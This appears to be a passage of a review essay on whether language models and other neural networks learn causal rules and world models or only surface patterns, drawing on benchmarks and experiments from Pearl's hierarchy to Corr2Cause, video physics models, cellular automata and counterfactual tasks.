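Pearl argues that a system which optimises a property of its data, "making no reference to the world outside the data", stays at the first level of his causal hierarchy, association. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that a passive learner's data need not be purely observational. For example, someone who reads about a drug trial is learning passively from experimental results.

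Suppose the text in the two-variable example also includes records that read "someone set X to 1", followed by the value of Y. If X causes Y, a model with the right direction predicts Y = 1 with probability 0.9 and has an average loss of 0.47 bits on these records, while a model with the wrong direction predicts 0.5 and has a loss of 1 bit. Next-token training now favors the right direction because the text includes interventions. Text can also state directly that X causes Y.

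In this way a model can learn causes that people have already found. Lampinen's team tested whether passive training can also teach a method for finding new ones. They trained a transformer to imitate an expert in a simulated system of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed from one episode to the next. The expert first intervened on each variable to find the links, then used them to make a chosen variable as large as possible. In training, D never influenced E, even indirectly, though the two could be correlated. In the tests, the strongest causal path to E ran through D. The transformer ran its own experiments, found the new link and came close to the best possible score. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simpler strategies, such as following correlations or repeating whichever intervention had worked best. It could not succeed in the tests by observing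 alone.

Explanations can also affect which rule a network learns when several rules fit the training data. In another task, networks learned to pick the odd object out of a group. During training, the right object was odd in colour, shape and texture at once, so choosing by any of these features earned the same reward. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose the object with the odd shape when different objects were odd in each feature. The same was true for colour and texture.

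These networks were small and purpose-built. The researchers also gave a text version of the game to Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next token. In each game, a single hidden feature determined the right object, and the player could alter objects and see which choices won before making a final choice. The prompt contained four complete games in which the deciding feature was one of two, and in the new game it was a third. Chinchilla transferred the strategy to the new feature, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

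This is good evidence that next-token training doesn't limit a model to learning correlations. It is weaker evidence that such a model would experiment sensibly on its own, because the prompt demonstrated the method and only three features were possible. Interventions reported in ordinary text can also mislead. If doctors give a strong drug mainly to their sickest patients, the records may show more deaths among those who took it, even if the drug helps. Lampinen and colleagues accept that such confounding remains a problem for passive learners.

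### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, agree that text contains causal information but doubt that language models do more than repeat it. Their example is that air gets colder with altitude. A scientist can infer from measurements that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse, given suitable assumptions about the noise in them, whereas a language model can read this in Wikipedia. Zečević and colleagues call this a loophole in the hierarchy theorem, because the causal assumptions the theorem requires are themselves part of the observed data.

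They conjecture that a model answers causal questions correctly only because the facts were in its training data and repeating them lowered the training error. Proving this would take three steps: identifying the source of the causal facts in the training text, showing that those facts are the answers with the lowest training error, and showing that models give those answers. They consider the first two steps at least extremely difficult and test only the third.

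The formal version of the conjecture is weaker than the verbal explanation. Under the formal version, a model gives the correct causal answer exactly when that answer minimises training error. A model that had learned a general method for causal inference could also meet this condition, because its correct answers would lower training error.

Their experiments are mixed evidence for parroting. One set of 20 questions was about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 got 45 percent right, although answering "yes" every time would have scored 75 percent. GPT-4 got them all right, but an earlier version of the paper was public before GPT-4 was trained, so the training data may have included the questions. A smaller set included six questions about invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-3 got none right and GPT-4 got all six. No text states what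 a Quab causes, so GPT-4 can't have been repeating that fact. It may have learned the rule for combining causal claims from text, but it applied that rule to new terms.

Combining stated causes is still much easier than discovering one. Language models had scored well on a popular collection of 108 cause-and-effect pairs, but Zečević and colleagues point out that the models saw only the names of the variables, such as altitude and temperature, and none of the measurements. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can infer unknown causes, only that it can name known ones.

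### What a robust agent must contain

Two theorems state what an agent must have learned if it makes good decisions.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent whose decision does not influence the variables that determine how well it turns out. Someone intervenes on any of these variables, or chooses at random between interventions, and tells the agent which change was made. The agent must then choose well without further training. If it always chooses optimally, in almost all such tasks one can recover from its decisions every causal link among the variables that affect the outcome, along with their probabilities. If its decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly inaccurate and may lack some weak links.

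The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent has to guess Y in the two-variable example without seeing either variable. With probability q we set X to 1, and otherwise we set Y to 0. If X causes Y, then Y equals 1 with probability 0.9q, so the best guess switches from 0 to 1 when q passes 5/9. If Y causes X, the probability is only 0.5q, and guessing 1 is never better. Whether the guess switches therefore shows the direction of cause, and the value of q at which it switches shows the strength.

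Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions do affect the world. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see all of them and get from any one to any other, and the rules don't change over time. The agent receives goals made of up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. From its choices, one can then estimate the probability P that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

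√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method is to offer the agent two incompatible goals and observe which it pursues. For example, the agent could choose between making a transition happen at most k times in n attempts and making it happen more than k times. The value of k at which its choice switches indicates how probable the transition is. For P = 0.9, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error in this estimate is at most about 0.045.

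In their experiment with 20 states and five actions, the recovered probabilities were accurate on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to agents that can't see the whole state.

The 2025 theorem guarantees less about causes than the 2024 one. An agent can know how each action changes the state without knowing whether one part of the state causes another at the same moment. Agents that adapt to changes in the environment itself need that extra knowledge.

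Both theorems assume an agent with certain abilities and don't show that next-token training produces one. Richens and Everitt note that an incentive to learn a causal model isn't enough if the training data don't determine the model. A learner with only the original records of X and Y could not meet their assumptions, however long it trained. To apply either theorem to a language model, someone would first have to show that the model chooses well across the whole range of changes or goals. The taxi models often failed after one detour, which suggests that good performance on ordinary cases isn't enough to show this.

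The theorems also don't distinguish a compact rule from a huge lookup table. A Blockhead that stored the right decision for every intervention would satisfy the 2024 theorem, because its decisions would contain all the information in the causal model. Richens and colleagues likewise say that their result doesn't show whether an agent uses its world model to plan.

### Tests that hide the familiar answer

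In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a benchmark that tests whether models can infer causes without relying on causal facts they already know. Each question describes a closed system of two to six variables with names like A and B, and lists which are correlated and which become independent once others are known. It then gives a claim, such as "A directly causes C", which is valid only if it holds in every causal diagram that fits the list. No claim is valid with two variables, because a correlation between them fits causation in either direction, but about 19 percent of claims are valid with six.

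The main score, F1, combines the share of accepted claims that are valid with the share of valid claims that are accepted, and a perfect score is 100. GPT-4 scored 29.08, compared with 20.38 for random guessing. One version of GPT-3 scored 26.43 by accepting every claim, so GPT-4 did barely better than that.

Fine-tuning on about 200,000 questions raised the score of the best model, a version of RoBERTa, to 94.74. When the researchers reworded the claims, the score fell to 55.45, and when they reversed the alphabet so that A became Z, it fell to 67.87. The correct answers had not changed, so the model had relied heavily on the wording and the letters.

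A short program can answer these questions perfectly using the PC algorithm. The algorithm first links every pair of variables, then removes a link whenever the pair is independent given some set of other variables. It then looks for common effects, like C in the earlier example, and works out any other directions these imply. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) led five models through the algorithm one question at a time. All five improved, and the results held up when the researchers renamed variables or reworded claims.

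Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) did something similar in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* with reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning and write out their reasoning at length before they answer. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66.28 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.57 when a single prompt described the whole algorithm. They scored 83.83 and 79.83 when each of four stages had its own prompt.

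These scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's 29.08, because GPT-4 had to find a method itself. They show that a model with later training can carry out much of a causal algorithm it is given, but not that it would have chosen the algorithm or that next-token training alone would have been enough. Both models date from early 2025, so current systems may well do better.

Newer benchmarks make the task harder or broader. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) adds 18,000 questions about causal graphs of depth 7 to 24, while the original benchmark stops at depth 6. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026) tests models on several others, including CLadder, which covers all three of Pearl's levels, and Executable Counterfactuals, which contains counterfactual questions about code and maths problems. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language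 Models* (2025) builds questions from recent news articles. Models are less likely to have read the answers to these, but a new article can still describe a familiar kind of cause, such as a storm that closes an airport.

The strongest recent result comes from *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI data science agents reason about causes. GPT-6 had a pass rate of 96.1 percent, compared with 78.7 percent for Gemini and 68.6 percent for Fable. The margins of error are wide (83.6 to 99.2 percent for GPT-6). Pass rates also don't show how much an agent relied on the data rather than on what it already knew about the subject.

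One way to find out would be to give an agent the same experimental data twice, first with the real variable names and then with the names swapped. An agent that infers the cause from the data would find the same link between the same columns both times. If the original data showed that altitude determines temperature, the relabeled data would show that temperature determines altitude, but an agent that only names known causes would still report that altitude determines temperature.

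## How do rule learners and pattern learners differ on unfamiliar cases?

A model that has learned the generating rule should make different mistakes on unfamiliar cases than a model that has learned a surface pattern. Swapping variable names is one way to test for this, because the two models then give different answers. Researchers can look for such differences wherever they know the true law and can measure how far a case lies from the training data.

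### A curve that imitates gravity

Suppose a learner sees the strength of a force at the distances r = 1, 1.5 and 2, and the true law is 1/r². The three values are 1, 0.444 and 0.25. Exactly one quadratic passes through them:

q(r) = (26r² − 105r + 115)/36.

Between r = 1 and r = 2, this quadratic is never more than 8 percent off. Just past r = 2 it turns upwards, so the predicted force grows with distance. It is 12 percent too strong at r = 2.1, 8.5 times the true value at r = 3, and 49 times the true value at r = 4.

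A learner that assumes a power law, F = k/rⁿ, needs only two of the points to find k = 1 and n = 2, and is then right at every distance. If noisy data led it to n = 2.05 instead, its force would be 7 percent too weak at r = 4 and 21 percent too weak at r = 100. This learner succeeds because it assumed the right kind of formula, and it would fail if the true force followed the quadratic.

More data also helps the two learners differently. A fourth measurement at r = 4 lets the first learner fit a cubic, which removes the error there. But at r = 3 the cubic still gives a force three times as strong as the true attraction, and at r = 8 it gives a repulsion more than 1,800 times as strong.

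A real network might differ from both learners by containing several local rules, such as one formula for distances r between 1 and 2 and another for distances between 3 and 5. Such a network could be accurate at r = 4 but wrong at r = 2.5, which would puzzle someone who knew only about the training data between 1 and 2.

| | Generating rule | One smooth pattern | Patchwork of local rules |
|---|---|---|---|
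| Where errors appear | Where the rule itself stops holding | Outside the training range | Between patches and beyond them |
| How errors grow with distance from the data | Slowly | Quickly and steadily | Irregularly |
| Examples needed for a new task | Enough to set a few constants | Enough to cover the new range | Few if an existing patch fits, many otherwise |
| What more data repairs | Small errors in the constants, everywhere at once | The range that the new data cover | The patches that the new data reach |

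The first column assumes that the learner has found the rule that generates the data. Kepler's ellipses are also a rule, but they fail when the star's mass changes, so *From Kepler to Newton* predicts that a mechanism will extrapolate better.

### Balls that change speed

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested video generators on simple mechanics. They trained the models from scratch on up to 3 million simulated videos of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling in a curve. The generators are diffusion models rather than language models, though they also use transformers. They start from random noise and gradually remove it until a video remains. Each model received the first three frames, enough to work out the velocity, and had to produce the other 29.

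The balls in the training videos moved at speeds between 1 and 4. On new videos in that range, a model with 310 million weights had an average velocity error of 0.012 for a ball moving at constant speed. Measuring speed from video introduces an error of 0.010 by itself, so the model's predictions were nearly perfect. For speeds below 0.8 or above 4.5, or balls of unfamiliar sizes, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large.

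The rule in this task is only that the ball keeps its velocity, yet neither more data nor larger models reliably reduced the error. A medium-sized model had an error of 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million. In the collision task, supplying the starting state as numbers didn't help either, so the errors probably didn't come from misreading speeds in the images. The researchers also fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, which had already been trained on internet videos. Its error was 0.05 inside the range and 0.91 outside it, worse than that of a model trained from scratch.

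The models also made errors inside the overall range of training speeds when the data had a wide gap. After training on speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, a model shown a ball at an intermediate speed tended to speed it up or slow it down towards one of the familiar ranges. With a narrower gap, it mostly kept the right speed. A straight line fitted to the two ranges would have got the middle right, since the later speed equals the earlier one. So these models behaved more like a learner that looks up similar cases than like the quadratic.

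Kang and colleagues use the term case-based generalisation for copying the closest training example. They trained models on videos of fast balls and tested them on slow ones. When all the training balls moved right, the models tended to speed up the slow balls. When the training data also included mirrored videos, a slow ball moving right sometimes reversed direction. The researchers suggest that the reversed videos were the closest match, but they weren't the closest in velocity. A ball moving right at speed 1 differs by 1.5 from the slowest training ball moving right and by 3.5 from the slowest one moving left. If the model copies the closest example, it must be using more than velocity to judge which is closest.

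After training on red balls and blue squares, a model that was shown a red square turned it into a red ball, and it turned a blue ball into a blue square, in all 1,400 tests. In similar comparisons, the models preserved colour most strongly, then size, then velocity, and shape least. One possible explanation is the number of pixels each change affects. Recolouring an object changes nearly all its pixels, while turning a square into a ball changes mainly the corners. When the researchers used rings instead of squares, so that a change of shape altered many more pixels, a red ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring.

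In every training video, red objects were round and objects kept their shape. The data didn't determine which pattern should hold when the two conflicted, and the model made red objects round instead of preserving their shape, which is physically wrong.

The models did much better with new combinations of familiar parts. In a busier simulation, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight types of object, such as bars and jars, which makes 70 combinations. Ten people judged whether the generated videos of new combinations looked physically possible. They judged that 67 percent looked wrong after training on 6 combinations, 18 percent after 30 and 10 percent after 60. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, so the experiment doesn't fully separate variety from quantity. But the first 6 combinations already included every pair of object types, so a model that had learned how each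 pair interacts should have needed few others.

Newer tests of video models are consistent with this. In *Apple-π* (2026), models did worse when they had to use the result of one physical law, such as the velocity after a collision, as the starting point for another. Scale does help on many ordinary scenes. In *LikePhys* (2025), larger models and larger training sets led to fewer errors on an intuitive physics test.

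### The same equation at a different time step

Researchers also train large networks to forecast physical fields, such as fluid flow, hoping to reuse one model for many systems. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five such network designs on eight known equations. They varied the complexity of the starting pattern and the time between frames, with five levels of each. Only 3 of the 25 combinations appeared in training. Each model received five frames and predicted the next ten.

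Changing the time step is an especially good test of whether a model has learned the law. The researchers simulated each system once and changed the step by skipping more or fewer frames. The equation stayed the same, so a model that had learned it would only have to calculate over a longer or shorter interval.

The models' average relative error was 0.225 on the training conditions, 0.282 on new combinations of familiar levels, 0.287 with unfamiliar starting patterns and 0.428 with unfamiliar time steps. For waves, the error rose about ninefold whether the time steps were longer or shorter than those in training, even though a shorter step leaves less change to predict.

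Chu and colleagues describe the models as "conditional rather than universal generalists", and some of their results suggest that the models generalize well in some cases and poorly in others. With unfamiliar time steps, the median error was 1.9 times the error on the training conditions, but the mean was 4.8 times, because a minority of cases had much larger errors. For some equations, the error was lower on unfamiliar starting patterns than on the training conditions, perhaps because the unfamiliar patterns were simpler.

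Part of this unevenness comes from the measure, which divides by the error on training conditions and so makes a rise from 0.01 to 0.09 look as serious as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The models were also off by more than a fifth of the field's size on average even on familiar conditions, so these results can't show whether a model that fits its training cases well learns the law.

The usual remedies reduced errors in some cases and increased them in others. A training mixture with more complex cases lowered the error by 9.5 percent in one complex condition and raised it by 7.6 percent in a simple one. Earlier training on other physics data made results worse for 15 of the 40 pairings of design and equation. In one design, earlier training tripled the error on one equation and cut it by 38 percent on another. The largest version of a model performed best in 23 of the 40 pairings. All the mixtures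 contained the same amount of data, so the study doesn't show what effect a much larger training set would have.

### Nearly every cell right

A cellular automaton, such as John Conway's Game of Life, is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to its own state and its neighbours' states. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) used an eight-by-eight wraparound grid of black and white cells. A cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and how many of its eight neighbours are black. A rule is therefore a table with 2 × 9 = 18 rows, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible rules.

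The researchers trained networks on half of the rules. In the main test, a network saw eight frames produced by a rule from the other half and had to predict all 512 cells of the next eight frames correctly. A convolutional network, a standard design for images, got 96.3 percent of cells right but predicted every cell correctly in only 18.9 percent of the sequences. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have gotten almost no sequences entirely right. The mistakes must cluster in some sequences, as expected when each wrong cell affects later frames.

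Unfamiliarity explains little of this failure. The same network completed 22.6 percent of sequences for rules from the training half, only slightly more than for new rules. A four-layer transformer completed 86.7 percent for familiar rules and 85.6 percent for new ones. Because each network scored about the same on familiar and new rules, the networks had probably learned a general but unreliable method for inferring a rule from examples, rather than memorising individual rules.

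Guo and Liu traced the failures to three causes and found a small change that repaired each:

- **Neighbours in space.** A transformer that read the grid as one long line completed 39.1 percent of Game of Life sequences. Of its errors, 95 percent were in the border cells, where the grid wraps around. Encoding each cell's row and column separately raised the score to 100 percent.
- **Before and after.** To infer a rule, a model must connect each situation with what followed it one frame later. Attaching each cell's neighbourhood from the previous frame raised a small transformer's score on new rules from 25.8 to 99.9 percent.
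- **Order of prediction.** A diffusion model that generated all eight frames together completed 42.2 percent of Game of Life sequences. With the same weights, it completed 99.9 percent when it finished each frame before starting the next.

Changing the order of prediction did not alter the weights, so the diffusion model had already learned the rule well enough, and the way it generated frames had hidden this. The other two changes built in structure that suits automata, as the graph network's design suited gravity. The researchers could choose that structure because they knew the rules were local. A model with this structure and 2,600 weights was exact on new rules, while a standard transformer with 6.6 million weights completed only 52.7 percent of sequences.

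The right structure can also help a learner generalize to larger objects. According to *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization* (2026), if a rule combines the same features with the same weights at every size, a learner can apply the weights it found on small objects to larger ones without increasing its prediction error. Guo and Liu worked mainly with one grid size, so their results don't test this.

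Even networks with suitable structure had trouble with rare situations. One design averaged 99.7 percent on new rules, and every training run that fell short had missed one of the two rarest rows of the table, each of which applied to about 0.2 percent of cells. More training did not fix this. In a harder test, the eight frames never showed the row the network needed, but the network could infer it from a regularity shared by all the rules. Only 0.18 percent of training cells required that inference. Training three times as long at this natural rate never helped as much as raising the share of such cells to 10 percent.

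### Can enough data make every case familiar?

One could argue that extrapolation rarely matters in practice, because nearly every case given to a model trained on enough varied data will resemble its training examples. A model that interpolates well would then almost always be right.

This argument depends on what counts as resembling the data. One common definition counts a case as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training data, the region inside a skin stretched tightly around the points. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) show that new cases almost never fall inside the hull when the data have many dimensions. If points are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside only when there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points. For 100 dimensions, that is about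 11 trillion points, and even a tiny colour photograph has thousands of dimensions. Image classifiers still work well on new photographs, so the researchers conclude that falling outside the hull is a poor predictor of whether a model will be right.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that the relevant space is the network's internal description of the images. He compressed the activations of small image classifiers to eight or even four numbers with almost no loss of accuracy, and most test images then fell inside the hull of the training images. Balestriero and colleagues had warned that such compression can make outlying points appear to lie inside. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did. The experiment with missing speeds supports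 this finding, because the video model failed at a speed of 2.5 even though that speed lies inside the hull of a training set with speeds near 1 and near 4.

If resemblance means closeness, the coverage argument explains why the video models improved as their training data included more of the 70 combinations. It also fits the taxi model trained on random walks, which usually reached its destination after detours even though its map was inconsistent. But covering combinations one by one soon requires far more data, because there are 70 ways to choose four objects from 8 and 3.9 million ways to choose four from 100. A learner with a rule for each pair of objects would need only 4,950 rules for 100 objects.

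Rare events are harder to cover in training data because there are so many kinds. Suppose a million kinds of event each occur once in a billion cases. Together they make up 0.1 percent of all cases. A training set of a billion cases contains each kind once on average, but it misses about 37 percent of the kinds. *Is Sora a World Simulator?* (2024) raises this problem for driving, where a world model would need to simulate rare events on the road. Developers can add simulated examples, as the automaton experiment suggests they should, but only for events they have thought of.

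In a new regime, such as after a star loses half its mass, the law or its constants change, so the old data describe a different system. Even a learner that has the right kind of law then needs a few new observations. *InPhyRe Discovers* (2025) tested whether large multimodal models, which process both text and images, can adapt to a change of law, using simulated videos of collisions that broke the usual laws of physics. The models struggled to infer the altered rules.

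A learner can fail to predict the effect of a causal intervention even when the case looks familiar. In the earlier example of X and Y, a learner can see every combination of values without finding out which variable is the cause, whereas a few hundred experimental records would settle the question. For video, the survey *World Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a model can learn how an environment works from passive recordings or must act on the environment and see what changes.

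## Do current language models apply the rules they can state?

A commercial language model can recite Newton's law and solve textbook exercises with it, unlike a transformer trained only on coordinates. It is still uncertain whether the model uses the law when a problem requires it but doesn't name it.

### Orbits with unlabelled forces

In an appendix to *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and his colleagues tested whether OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro apply the rules they can state. They gave each model five orbits of 450 points, along with the force on the planet at 10 points of each orbit, without saying that these values were forces. They then asked the models to predict the values at the other points, and most of the predictions were poor.

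This calculation is short under Newton's law because, as in the earlier force tests, one known value determines all the others on the same orbit. The other nine allow a check, because force times r² should be the same for all of them.

The models may have failed because they did not recognise that gravity was involved, or because they recognised it but made mistakes in calculating 2,200 values. The long lists of numbers may also have been part of the difficulty, since even a pattern learner should have done fairly well on many orbits. The force changes smoothly, and ten known values allow reasonable interpolation. Telling the models that the values were gravitational forces, or letting them write and run a program, would help to separate these explanations. Without those comparisons, the test suggests that three models from 2025 did not reliably recognise when the law applied. It is much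 weaker evidence about whether they could apply the law once they had recognised that it was relevant.

### Counting pulleys

A pulley system's mechanical advantage is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a load. With an advantage of 2, a person pulls half as hard but has to pull the rope twice as far. In simple systems, the advantage equals the number of stretches of rope that hold up the load. A pulley that only redirects the rope doesn't increase the advantage.

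Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and two versions of GPT-4 on 810 pulley diagrams. The models saw only the code that draws the diagrams, so they had to work out from coordinates how the parts connected. The mechanical advantage they had to estimate ranged from 1 to 5, and the researchers added redirecting pulleys and unconnected parts. GPT-4o did best, giving the exact answer in 26.1 percent of trials, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing among the five values.

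The models' estimates still tended to rise with the true mechanical advantage, mainly because the models gave higher estimates to systems with more pulleys. This heuristic is useful because systems with a greater advantage usually have more pulleys, but it fails when a pulley only redirects the rope. When the researchers controlled for the number of pulleys and other features, only GPT-4o's estimates still rose with the true advantage.

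In a second experiment, the models compared a working system with the same parts placed at random. They correctly gave the working system the greater advantage in 80.7 percent of trials. In a third, the parts of the useless system were neatly connected, but pulling the rope put no force on the weight. GPT-4o and Claude, the only models still available, averaged 50.8 percent, no better than guessing. GPT-4o alone scored slightly above chance, but it didn't do well on the same pairs when the researchers swapped left and right. Apparently the models could recognize randomly placed parts but couldn't work out whether pulling the rope would put force on the weight.

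The models' explanations were unreliable even when their answers were right. GPT-4 chose the correct system in one case but explained that it had more pulleys, when both had three. *LLMs have "mental" models* (2025), a conference abstract by the same researchers, reports 84 percent on the second experiment, which matches the average without GPT-4o. It concludes that language models manipulate internal world models but doesn't mention the third experiment, which makes that conclusion much harder to defend.

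The code may have caused some of the errors, since a model that has learned the rule for pulleys can still fail to reconstruct a diagram from coordinates. *Probing Mechanical Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4o did particularly well on pulley problems in a test of models that process images. It suggests that models may be using shortcuts because pulleys are so common in teaching materials. The newest model in Robertson and Wolff's study dates from November 2024, so their results can't show how 2026 models would do.

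### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

A model that has learned a general procedure should still be able to apply it when a usual assumption changes. Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) with 11 altered tasks, including addition in base 9, where each place is worth nine times the one to its right. To add 25 and 36 in base 9, a solver adds 5 and 6 to get eleven, which is one nine and two, then writes 2 and carries 1. The method is the same as in base 10, but the answer is 62 instead of 61.

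GPT-4 got every two-digit sum right in base 10 but 23.4 percent right in base 9. Asking it to reason step by step raised the base 9 score to 38.6 percent. To check whether GPT-4 had understood the altered conditions, the researchers also asked it easier questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. The table gives GPT-4's percentage accuracy on some of the tasks with step-by-step reasoning.

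| Task and change | Usual version | Altered version | Check of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Working out a program's output, when lists start at 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Placing objects on a map, with north and south swapped | 98.0 | 71.0 | 100 |
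| Judging whether a conclusion follows, from premises that contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

Half the chess openings were legal, so the score on the altered version of chess is close to chance. GPT-4 could identify the new positions of the knights and bishops but hardly used them when judging whether an opening was legal.

GPT-4's accuracy at addition depended more on how familiar the base was than on how close it was to base 10. Without step-by-step reasoning, it got 82.3 percent of sums right in base 8, which programmers use, and did worse in base 9, which is closer to base 10. Someone following the general rule for addition would find the two bases about equally difficult.

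But GPT-4 had done more than memorise the usual version of each task. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4 percent. Models that did better on the usual tasks also tended to do better on the altered ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They also acknowledge that an altered task may be harder in itself, and that people with little time might do worse on it too.

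A similar dispute concerned letter puzzles that use a shuffled alphabet. If the alphabet begins q, m, t, b, for example, changing the last letter of "q m t" to the next one gives "q m b". Critics used these puzzles to question earlier evidence that language models can reason by analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* with evidence that models can also solve the shuffled versions.

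Wu's figures come from an early GPT-4. The model improved when given examples, which suggests that its weakness in base 9 was not a fixed limit. Current models can reason at much greater length and probably handle such simple changes well, but a smaller gap could remain between common and rare versions of harder tasks.

### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

A rule such as "replace each letter with the one three places earlier" determines the answer regardless of how common the resulting words are. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by McCoy and colleagues, predicts that language models will nevertheless be more accurate when the right answer is probable text. In their tests, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 percent of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 percent when it was improbable.

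This is what one would expect from a model that combines imperfect decoding with its knowledge of ordinary text. By Bayes' rule, the odds of two possible answers are

P(A | input) / P(B | input) = [P(input | A) / P(input | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

Suppose answer A is correct and the model's decoding favours it over answer B by 100 to 1, but B is a thousand times as common in text. Combining the two, the model will favour B by 10 to 1. A model that decoded perfectly would rule out B, however common it was. Sensitivity to the answer's probability therefore shows that the model applies the rule unreliably, not that it lacks the rule.

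The same group later tested OpenAI's o1, a model optimised for reasoning. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show* (2024) reports large improvements in many of the tests. But in all four tasks (decoding ciphers, translating into Pig Latin, swapping articles and reversing lists of words), o1 was still more accurate when the answer was probable. Better reasoning should shrink this effect, since it makes the decoding more exact. It is unclear how much of the effect remains in the models of 2026, because o1 is two years old.

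### Reversed facts, altered sums and taller towers

If A is the mother of B, then B is a child of A. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that language models often fail to make this step. They called this failure the reversal curse. They fine-tuned models on invented facts of the form "[name] is [description]". When given the description, the models assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. In a test with real celebrities, GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33 percent of the time.

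Next-token training helps explain this. A sentence in which A comes before B trains the model to predict B from A, but not A from B. Models can usually reverse a fact stated in the prompt, so they can apply the rule, but they don't automatically apply it to facts stored in their weights. A current model may avoid the problem because its training data included the fact in both orders, or because it reasons through possible celebrities and recalls each one's parents. A correct answer therefore wouldn't show that the model stores facts in a reversible form.

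GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, changes the names and numbers in school maths problems. Many models did worse when the numbers changed, although the best ones barely did. Adding an irrelevant remark reduced accuracy much more, by up to 65 percent. In a problem about counting fruit, for instance, models subtracted pieces just because they were smaller than average. They may have learned that every number in a school problem usually matters, which is a pattern in how people write such problems, not a rule of arithmetic. These results apply to models from 2024, and we can no longer learn much about the leading systems from such simple problems.

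Another group at Apple published a more contested study in June 2025. It tested reasoning models on puzzles that the researchers could make larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small towers, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number of discs grew, even when the researchers gave them the algorithm.

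Critics, including Alex Lawsen, replied that the largest puzzles tested how much a model could write out without making a mistake. Solving a Tower of Hanoi with N discs takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten. If a model gets 99 percent of its moves right, it will complete five discs about 73 percent of the time but ten discs only about once in 30,000 attempts. Its score can therefore collapse on larger puzzles even if it applies the rule just as reliably at each move. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that models could write a short program that solves a tower of 15 discs.

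These replies don't explain all of the failures. The Apple researchers reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made its first mistake in the ten-disc puzzle at around move 100, long before it ran out of space. It also failed a solvable river crossing that needs only 11 moves. The models probably knew the procedure for the tower puzzle but couldn't carry it out reliably for long. A 2026 system that can run programs could avoid that weakness by using a program to compute the moves, though this would not show that the network itself had become more reliable.

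### Do the answers come from memory?

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) examined the training text to find which documents had most influenced a model's answers, whereas the studies above examined the answers themselves. The models were two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights.

The direct way to measure a document's influence is to train the model again without it, which is far too expensive. The researchers used an approximation:

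influence of x on f = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x).

The formula estimates how much more probable the model's answer would be if document x had counted for more in training. In it, f is the log-probability of the answer, L(x) is the loss on document x, H describes how the training loss curves around the model's current weights, and ∇ stands for the direction in the weights that raises a quantity fastest.

They applied it to 5 million documents of 512 tokens each and to 80 questions per model. Half the questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The other half required short calculations, such as evaluating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line between two points, or solving a simple equation. The researchers chose kinds of calculation that the models got right at least 80 percent of the time.

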